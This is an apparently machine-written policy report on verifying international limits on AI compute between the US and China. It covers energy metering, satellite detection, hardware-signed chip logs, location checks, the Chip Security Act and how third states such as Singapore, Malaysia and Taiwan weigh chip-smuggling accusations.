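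The total energy used is an even weaker guide to how much computing took place. The cost of a single operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, then spend the energy saved on hidden work:

hidden work ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertain overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

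For example, suppose each declared operation could plausibly use anywhere from 10 to 15 units of energy. If the operator uses only 10 units for each, it can run half as many hidden operations, also at 10 units each, without exceeding the plausible total for the declared work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, a perfect energy meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059. A signed log of the declared jobs would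 help inspectors set up such checks, but a cap on total computing could not rely on energy measurements alone.

### False alarms and missed clusters

Cryptocurrency mines are a common source of false alarms for remote observers because, like AI clusters, they use a lot of power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest of which reach 500 megawatts. A Chinese analyst who looked only at power could mistake any of the bigger ones for an undeclared AI cluster. Ordinary cloud data centres cause the same problem. Analysts might have mistaken Horinger's northern zone for an AI cluster if they had counted buildings instead of cooling towers.

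Missed clusters are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and small ones draw about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A state could divide 100,000 H100s, which need about 190 megawatts, among 38 sites of 5 megawatts each. These sites would suit inference much better than training a single model.

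Some large sites are also hard to recognise. The standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious external fans. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could build a data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant, where a heavy electrical load attracts less attention.

A site with its own generators may not appear in grid data, but if it burns gas, satellites can sometimes detect the pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* used a NASA satellite to detect emissions from the gas plant that powers the Colossus 2 data centre from about 1.5 kilometres away. The emissions were far higher than the researchers expected from the plant's permit. The satellite's pixels cover 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the method works best for a large plant with few other sources nearby.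 It would not work for a cluster that ran on hydroelectric or nuclear power.

### Accusations in both directions

Satellite images require less trust in the accuser than sales records, court cases or company logs do, because any government can buy them. A government that distrusts American suppliers can buy from Airbus. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse for counting fans, but they show when someone cleared the land and put up a building. An accuser could still publish a real image of a cryptocurrency mine and call it an AI cluster, but other analysts could buy their own image of the site and dispute the claim.

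The accused state controls what satellites can photograph. Hiding a 5-megawatt cluster in an existing building would cost almost nothing, but hiding a 100-megawatt site would be expensive, and workers or neighbours might talk. Images are therefore strong evidence about large sites but weak evidence about small ones, whichever country is making the accusation.

Suppose Washington accused China of building an undeclared gigawatt cluster at a particular site. China could easily clear itself if the site was empty. If the site held a data centre, China would have to show what it was for, probably by letting inspectors in. An accusation that China had such a cluster somewhere on its territory would be much harder to refute, because the public surveys may have missed half or more of the world's AI compute.

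China would have a different problem supporting an accusation against the United States, which has so many large data centres that one more would hardly stand out. The US government could rent space for a secret cluster on a known commercial campus, and satellite images would show no new building.

On-site meters would help with that, but they need the host's consent and a design that both countries trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power sensors among six possible layers of verification and treats satellite images only as a supplement. It cautions that the sensors still need considerable research, including on tamper-proof enclosures. An innocent operator might accept a meter on the incoming cable more readily than an inspector's software, because the meter records power, not model weights. The Pentagon would probably object even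 to a meter at a classified site, because its readings would show when the computers were busy.

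## Hardware-attested logs and who controls the keys

A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, and perhaps that it is training a model, but not which chips did the work or what they were working on. The chips could record both in a log signed with keys stored in the hardware. Such a log could settle far more questions than a power reading, as long as both governments trusted the signatures.

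### One log entry, from key to rerun

Suppose a company declares a 90-day training run on 2,000 H100s, and one log entry covers one hour of it. The entry depends on a secret number in each chip, called the private key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine H100.

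When the server starts, the chip checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and firmware. The attestation identifies the firmware by its hash, a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The inspector sends a new random number for the chip to include in each attestation, so the company can't reuse an old one.

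Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for recording the work, in which firmware regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash. The log entry for our hour could contain hashes of the first and last snapshots, the data used in between and the training program, along with the time and the chips' identities. The weights and data stay on site.

The company could still drop an awkward entry later, so it also has to commit to the log. A commitment is a short number that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. In one common method, a Merkle tree, the company hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one number, the root, is left. It gives inspectors the root every day, and changing or removing an entry afterwards would produce a different root. In a log of a million entries, the company can prove that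 an entry belongs to the log by revealing that entry and 20 hashes, which total about 640 bytes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tree to check answers from models in the cloud. The provider commits to a record of the calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts of it. A full cryptographic proof would give more certainty, but it can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters.

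A commitment cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, so inspectors pick entries at random and rerun them on hardware that both sides trust. They load the first snapshot, feed in the declared data and compare the hash of the result with the one in the log.

The 90-day run has 2,160 one-hour log entries. If 5% of them are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. A trusted cluster of 100 chips would take 20 hours to repeat one hour's work by 2,000 chips, so rerunning all 59 entries would take seven weeks. One-minute entries would cut that to about 20 hours, but the company would have to store a snapshot every minute. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, the snapshots would fill about 260 petabytes. Ten-minute entries would require about 26 petabytes and eight days of reruns.

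Reruns also have to produce the same numbers as the original. AI chips add up many rounded numbers in parallel, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A cheater could blame any mismatch on rounding, or hide a message in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can exactly reproduce the results of modern software for running models if the operator reports certain details, so the check becomes pass or fail. It notes that DeepSeek's V4 report describes software of this kind that works with little loss of speed. Training is harder to repeat on a smaller cluster, because dividing the work differently changes the order of the sums unless the developer fixed that order in advance.

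A log like this could have settled part of the dispute over DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells. If DeepSeek had logged V4's training from the random starting weights to the finished ones, the last hash would have matched the published model and every entry would have identified the chips used. A log listing only Hoppers would have cleared DeepSeek of training V4 on Blackwells, even if the company had some elsewhere. DeepSeek can't make such a log now, because inspectors have to receive the commitments during the training run.

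### Taps, sensors and six layers

Inspectors can also monitor chips with separate devices, such as a network tap, which sits on a data cable and copies what passes through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, without either side having to trust a processor supplied by the other. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs match the hashed traffic. Someone could still carry a finished model out on a drive, so the site would also need guards or cameras.

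Power sensors, which can often distinguish training from inference, could also check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Rerunning a job on a trusted cluster shows roughly how much energy it should take. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy per operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so the same job may use a different amount of energy at the monitored site.

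Baker and colleagues combine these methods in six layers. Three are technical (on-chip security features, network taps and sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence). Any layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The layers are also meant to be largely independent, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat the rest.

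To see why independence matters, suppose each layer misses a violation 30% of the time. Two independent layers would both miss it 9% of the time, and all six less than 0.1% of the time. But suppose one company makes both the chips and the taps, and there is a 10% chance that it has built the same weakness into both. Those two layers would then both miss a violation about 18% of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

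More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six layers gave a false alarm at 2% of innocent sites, about 11% of those sites would set off at least one. The two governments would have to agree in advance on how many layers must point to a violation before anyone acts.

The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Baker and colleagues expect states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

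A cruder approach is to limit how fast data can travel through the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Ansari warns that new training methods need far less communication between chips, and that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

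### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

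Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 750 kilometres from the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not there or anywhere else in mainland China. The distance is probably well under 750 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

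A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Network congestion can also cause the same delay as distance. An honest owner can therefore use a fast reply to show that a chip hasn't been diverted, but an accuser can't use a slow one to prove that it has.

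Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is the private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A smuggler could put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia and run the chip in China. Even if the chip really is in Malaysia, its reply doesn't show who is renting it.

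Some checks need no keys. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours of a data centre in which a remote auditor directs the camera. These tours can detect diversion but do not stop a smuggled chip from working.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and signals to a landmark server. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published the following month would start the requirement within a year of enactment and apply it before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore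 need a check only if they were re-exported or transferred.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators were planning to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report posted by the Office of Senator Banks. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

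Congress had still not passed the Chip Security Act in mid-November. It was one of three chip bills that might go into the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Pressure for tighter controls was growing by then, and IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that senior lawmakers from both parties cited the allegations involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

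Nvidia already sells customers part of what the bill would require. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets them monitor chips in different data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, and smugglers would have good reason not to use it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling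 software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on H100s.

If the technology works, the strongest remaining objection is commercial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy from other countries. Foster's next proposal could add to that distrust, because it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would give Washington something close to the remote shutdown capability that the Chinese regulator suspected the H20 had.

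### When the accuser's side holds the keys

An inspector who accepts an H100's signature is trusting Nvidia. The company could in principle keep copies of the keys it installs, certify a key that belongs to no real chip, or sign firmware that records false figures. Nobody has shown that it has done any of these. But when the US government accuses a Chinese company, an American company subject to American law controls the evidence.

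If Washington published log entries signed by 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could reply that anyone with Nvidia's keys could have produced them on a laptop. A foreign government could not rule that out from the signatures alone, so the log would add little credibility to the accusation.

The same log would be far more convincing if it cleared the Chinese company by showing only lawfully bought Hoppers, because the American side could have faked the log but would have had no reason to fake that result. The company might still have faked it, because it has the chips. According to a RAND report cited by Ansari, the H100's security features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

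| Accusation | Who could fake the log | If the log supports the charge | If the log clears the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington accuses a Chinese site with Nvidia chips | The US side through the keys, the Chinese side by attacking the chips | Weak evidence | Fairly strong evidence |
| Beijing accuses an American site with Nvidia chips | The US side | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
| Washington accuses a Chinese site with Huawei chips | The Chinese side | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |

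The first clearing log counts as fairly strong because physical attacks are slow. A well-equipped state laboratory could cut into a chip and probe its circuits, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. A design flaw would be more dangerous, because an attacker who found one could exploit it on every chip. Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws in Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting data inside a processor.

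The last row will matter more as China replaces American chips. DeepSeek's planned site with at least 160,000 Huawei processors would probably produce logs signed with Huawei's keys, and Washington would have as much reason to doubt them as Beijing has to doubt Nvidia's. Similarly, Google runs many of its TPUs in its own data centres, so Chinese inspectors would depend on Google for both the keys and the logs.

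### Open designs, teardowns and shared keys

One remedy is a security circuit with an open-source design that anyone can inspect. Ansari names two that researchers have recommended for this purpose, OpenTitan and Caliptra. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so both governments would also want to take finished chips apart to check.

In a random teardown, inspectors choose chips from a delivery, strip them layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design. If only one chip in a thousand had altered circuits, they would need about 3,000 teardowns for a 95% chance of including one, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, that would destroy about $93 million of hardware. But a state that wanted to hide a large training run this way would have to alter many chips, so small samples could be enough.

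The inspectors also have to recognise an alteration. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its design still needs research. And a teardown can't reveal whether the maker kept copies of the keys.

Each government could install its own key, and a log entry would count only if it had both signatures. Neither side could then forge an entry alone. Both sides would also have to check the firmware, because if it recorded a false figure, that figure would still get both signatures.

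Ansari also discusses a more ambitious scheme in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. No prototype exists, and one unanswered question is what happens when a party does not respond. Requiring signatures only on the log is less risky, because a missing signature would cast doubt on an entry without stopping anyone's work.

With a jointly built device, the chipmaker would no longer hold the keys. In one proposal, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a small processor in a sealed enclosure monitors the data going into and out of the AI chip. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secrets and can disable the chip. Both countries could fit the same device to Nvidia and Huawei chips, and taking apart and inspecting a sample of the devices should cost much less than doing the same to the AI chips.

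*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari quotes the proposal's designers as saying that a high standard of physical security "could take several years". Ansari also says nobody has yet published how much such a device would reduce performance.

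A tap that only hashes traffic avoids some of these problems because it doesn't have to analyze the work or check whether it is allowed. That makes it a good candidate for a first joint device, although the operator still has to explain the traffic when inspectors ask.

### Declared chips and hidden sites

A log covers only the chips that report to it. At a declared site, inspectors can subtract the reported work from the total chip time available, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If logs and reruns account for 97% of that, about 650,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, so the remainder would not be enough to train a second V3 on similar chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 3% would be enough to train two.

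Hardware-attested logs can clear a declared site of a specific accusation, but not a whole country. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is breaking a compute limit, and that a cheating state is equally likely to use a declared or a hidden site. Perfect logs showing no violation at any declared site would lower that chance to about 11%. More logging could not lower it further, because the remaining suspicion concerns chips outside the logs, whether in a secret American military cluster or an undeclared Chinese one.

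Inspectors need to know how many chips exist to find hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together. If every chip were registered when it left the factory, inspectors could ask about any that never reported. As with on-site counts, however, the serial numbers would come from the chipmakers.

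### Pilots and timetables

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a scale from deployable to speculative and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are among the least mature. Inspections and cloud billing records are ready now. Commercial attestation of the kind built into the H100 needs some more engineering. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model and making attestation withstand attacks by a state all need research. The H100 version does not cover jobs spread over several chips, which include every large training run, though Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will.

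Ansari cites an estimate that methods built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread widely enough. If the work began in January 2027, these methods would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that verifying rules on data-centre AI appears possible sooner, within a few years, if governments make serious efforts. The two estimates may be compatible, because governments could install external devices without waiting for new chips.

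Two pilots should provide better evidence. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own test of network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's article, from the second half of 2026, gives no results for either pilot. Amodo is a hardware company that works on these devices, so a failure published by the team attacking Lucid's equipment would be more informative than Amodo's confidence.

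On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and describes three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also considers how to conduct verification research that both sides can trust, which matters because neither government is likely to accept a device that the other designed alone. The paper says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and it doesn't commit either government to anything.

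Other Chinese researchers are also interested. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and says developers should not be the only ones to hold them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes similar audit trails and hardware attestation among its options. Support for the general idea does not settle whose keys would sign the records.

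### Better monitoring and the secrets it reveals

More reliable technology might not make an agreement easier. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the data that shows compliance can also reveal secrets, and that better analysis extracts more evidence of compliance but also more secrets. Even a series of simple attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips are unavailable could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images and hiring data, or keep it until a better AI system can analyse it.

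Daley thinks this could start a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Daley's example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, where the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

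Supporters of verification reply that cryptography can let one side answer a question about its private data without revealing the data. Lawfare describes methods in which one side runs an agreed program on its data and shows only the result, and the other side can confirm that the correct program ran on the correct data. The strictest form is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

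Such proofs are still too slow for large training runs, so Shavit proposed reruns on a trusted cluster instead. There may also be theoretical obstacles. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses earlier work proving that some computations that draw on an outside source of answers are hard to verify quickly, even when nothing has to be kept private. The paper is about AI systems' outputs, not their compute logs.

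Daley accepts that a well-designed protocol can limit what its own messages reveal. Recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. But this work doesn't show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state, and it can't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Daley therefore proposes "filterability", which would require the system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept.

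How much a compute-limit check reveals depends largely on how often inspectors ask and who chooses the question. Asking each quarter whether every training run was below the agreed limit would reveal at most four bits of information a year, because each answer is yes or no. If inspectors could choose a new limit each time, ten questions could narrow down the size of the largest run to within about a thousandth of the possible range. Sending the log's root at fixed times, whether or not the chips were busy, would also hide the timing of experiments.

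These precautions make Daley's cycle less likely at commercial sites, where the data centre is publicly known and the secrets are mostly weights, data and methods. They help much less at a classified site, because its operator would first have to declare it, and the location and number of chips may be what the government most wants to hide.

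## How third states judge accusations in each direction

Third states, meaning governments other than those of the United States and China, often have to decide how to respond to accusations they cannot check. If Washington tells Malaysia that a data centre in Johor is passing chips to China, Malaysian officials can send inspectors, ask for proof or do nothing, and each choice may lose the country money or goodwill. Third states therefore have motives of their own, and anyone using their verdicts as evidence has to allow for those motives as well as the accuser's.

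### What third states stand to gain and lose

Malaysia perhaps has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% (RM123.5 billion) of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about RM60 billion, and China invested about RM38 billion. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia therefore risks losing those customers if it acts on a smuggling accusation and losing its supply of chips if it ignores one.

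An accusation can also do damage before anyone has tested it. Teoh reports that the Malaysian data-centre owner YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in the week the allegations about Megaspeed and Nvidia's Jensen Huang became front-page news. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled.

Singapore's main concern is its reputation as a trading hub, which suffers if smugglers use its companies or if it seems to take orders from Washington. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to host American chips on a very large scale and need US licences to do so. This gives them good reason to look strict about diversion to China, but China is also a major buyer of their oil. They might gain if Washington came to distrust data centres in Southeast Asia and sent more chips to the Gulf.

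US allies have mixed incentives. Dutch and Japanese companies sell chipmaking equipment to China and South Korean companies sell memory there, so a government that endorses an American accusation may soon have to restrict its own exporters. These governments also rely on the United States for protection and intelligence, so it is awkward for them to call an American claim false.

Buyers of cheap Chinese models may have to switch to something more expensive if they believe the accusations about distillation. A government that already wants Huawei's chips can use China's claim about backdoors in Nvidia's chips to justify buying them. Many countries buy from both sides. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that European companies and public bodies use both DeepSeek and the American models it allegedly copied.

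### The State Department cable of April 2026

In a cable on 24 April 2026, the US State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise Chinese distillation with their host governments. Washington sent Beijing a separate message. The cable names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). Its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". A foreign ministry could reasonably expect a later request, perhaps to stop buying the models.

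The cable made a charge about how Chinese companies had trained their models, along with claims about how well the models work. It instructed American diplomats to say that distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks but do not match the full performance of the originals, and that their developers deliberately strip out security protections. A host government can test these claims itself because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A ministry could run V4 on its own computers, try it on its own paperwork and see whether it answers dangerous questions that American models refuse.

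The results would not show whether DeepSeek had copied anything, because a developer can build a poor or unsafe model without copying. Judging the copying charge still requires the American access logs and DeepSeek's training data.

China's embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development". Earlier that week it had responded to similar White House accusations by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, but it had previously said that it trained V3 on material collected from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. This statement is more specific than the embassy's reply, but it concerns an older model and does not rule out training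 on ChatGPT output that other people had posted online.

It is hard to trace any government's later decision to the cable. Dawn notes that many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy. These bans do not show that the governments believe the distillation charge, because a fear that officials' data will end up in China would justify them even if the charge were false.

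Three US security agencies made the accusation in a public advisory in September. Just after China replied, The Next Web reported that no European regulator had commented. This was very soon after the advisory, and the EU's AI Office has a small team. Regulators may also have had no case to open, since distillation is not clearly illegal. Governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf would normally answer an American diplomat in private, so public silence from them would reveal little about what their officials believed.

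### Singapore's fraud case and the Megaspeed investigation

Southeast Asian governments have been much more open about chips, partly because the chips pass through places their own police and customs officers can search. Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip-off that servers that might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and possibly further, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February 2025. They allege that the men deceived the server makers Dell and Super Micro about where the servers would end up, in transactions worth $390 million (The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

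Charging buyers with lying to suppliers lets Singapore act without enforcing American law, because such lies can be a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules. However, a court could convict a buyer of lying about the servers' destination without establishing that the servers reached China.

In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies in the case, and by then the authorities had seized or frozen more than S$56 million of assets (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). On 13 November a fifth person, the company director Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be about 7,300. But Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) says only that the servers in the wider case may have contained Nvidia chips.

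Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs officers began investigating in February 2025, and no foreign government had asked them to. The ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials made a voluntary check at the company.

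US agencies say they opened their own investigation in 2024 (The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026). If both accounts are right, the two governments came to suspect Megaspeed separately. That is stronger evidence than one government repeating the other's suspicion, unless both started from the same tip-off or shipping record.

The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. To find out, they needed records from abroad, including from Super Micro, which the ministry says provided limited cooperation. Singapore asked the US authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and repeatedly from September. By November 2026 it had received only "limited information or assistance".

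In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

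This outcome is only weak evidence of innocence, because the police lacked records that might have shown guilt. It is not evidence either way on whether Huang was a Chinese spy, since the police did not investigate espionage.

The US government may have had a good reason to hold back in 2025, because prosecutors would not have wanted to reveal their case against Super Micro's co-founder before filing charges in March 2026. That explains less of the delay after March. Senior Singaporean and US officials discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). That month, House Democrats asked for records on whether US officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes.

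An accuser usually gains from helping foreign police who are willing to test its claim. Carnegie and Carson suggest that states pass sensitive intelligence to an outside body confidentially, and this could apply here too, since Singapore did not need Washington to publish anything. If the United States keeps withholding ordinary sales records after its case is public, other governments have reason to trust its claims about Megaspeed a little less.

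### Malaysian permits and Taiwan's indictment

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. It does not require a licence to import them, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Customs officers can therefore intercept chips leaving without a permit, but the government can't tell who has the chips that stay in Malaysia.

The permit rule has produced some physical evidence. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs officers found 30 misdeclared AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 and linked them to a syndicate behind at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total. That is about $25 million, or less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records.

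Malaysian ministers have been less consistent about Megaspeed. On 10 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the company's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared anyone. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit by 18 November. The next day a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

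During those eight days, US agencies had publicly described their own investigation and announced new licence rules. But on 18 November Johari said that Malaysia had still received no evidence of re-exports by data-centre tenants. He asked for the shipping manifests and added, "We cannot simply accuse." The decision to investigate is therefore better evidence of the pressure on Malaysia than of where the chips are.

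On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, because his officials lacked complete records (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The request was reasonable, and the names can be checked. But Malaysia could have required importers to register with its own government, and a host country that collects few records can more easily avoid answering questions about what happened.

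In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that would be about 590 chips. The allegation goes further than Singapore's fraud charges because it includes the destination. Prosecutors who just wanted to please Washington would have had reason to claim that more than 74 of the servers reached China. But no court has tested the allegation yet, and Taiwan is not neutral, since it depends on American military support against Beijing.

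### Findings against the finder's interest

A finding of smuggling is more believable when it comes from a government that would rather not find any. We can estimate how much more from the earlier example, in which the listener sees a 27% chance of a violation after hearing the accusation, and an impartial inquiry detects 80% of violations with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Suppose a reluctant host runs the same inquiry but hides half of its positive results, whether or not they are correct. It would announce a violation in 40% of guilty cases and 2.5% of innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio would still be 16. Now suppose an eager government announces every positive result and also announces a violation in half of the cases where its inquiry found none. It would announce a violation in 90% of guilty cases and 52.5% of innocent ones, which lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

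| Who runs the inquiry | Belief after it announces a violation | Belief after it announces none |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial government | 86% | 7% |
| Reluctant government | 86% | 19% |
| Eager government | 39% | 7% |

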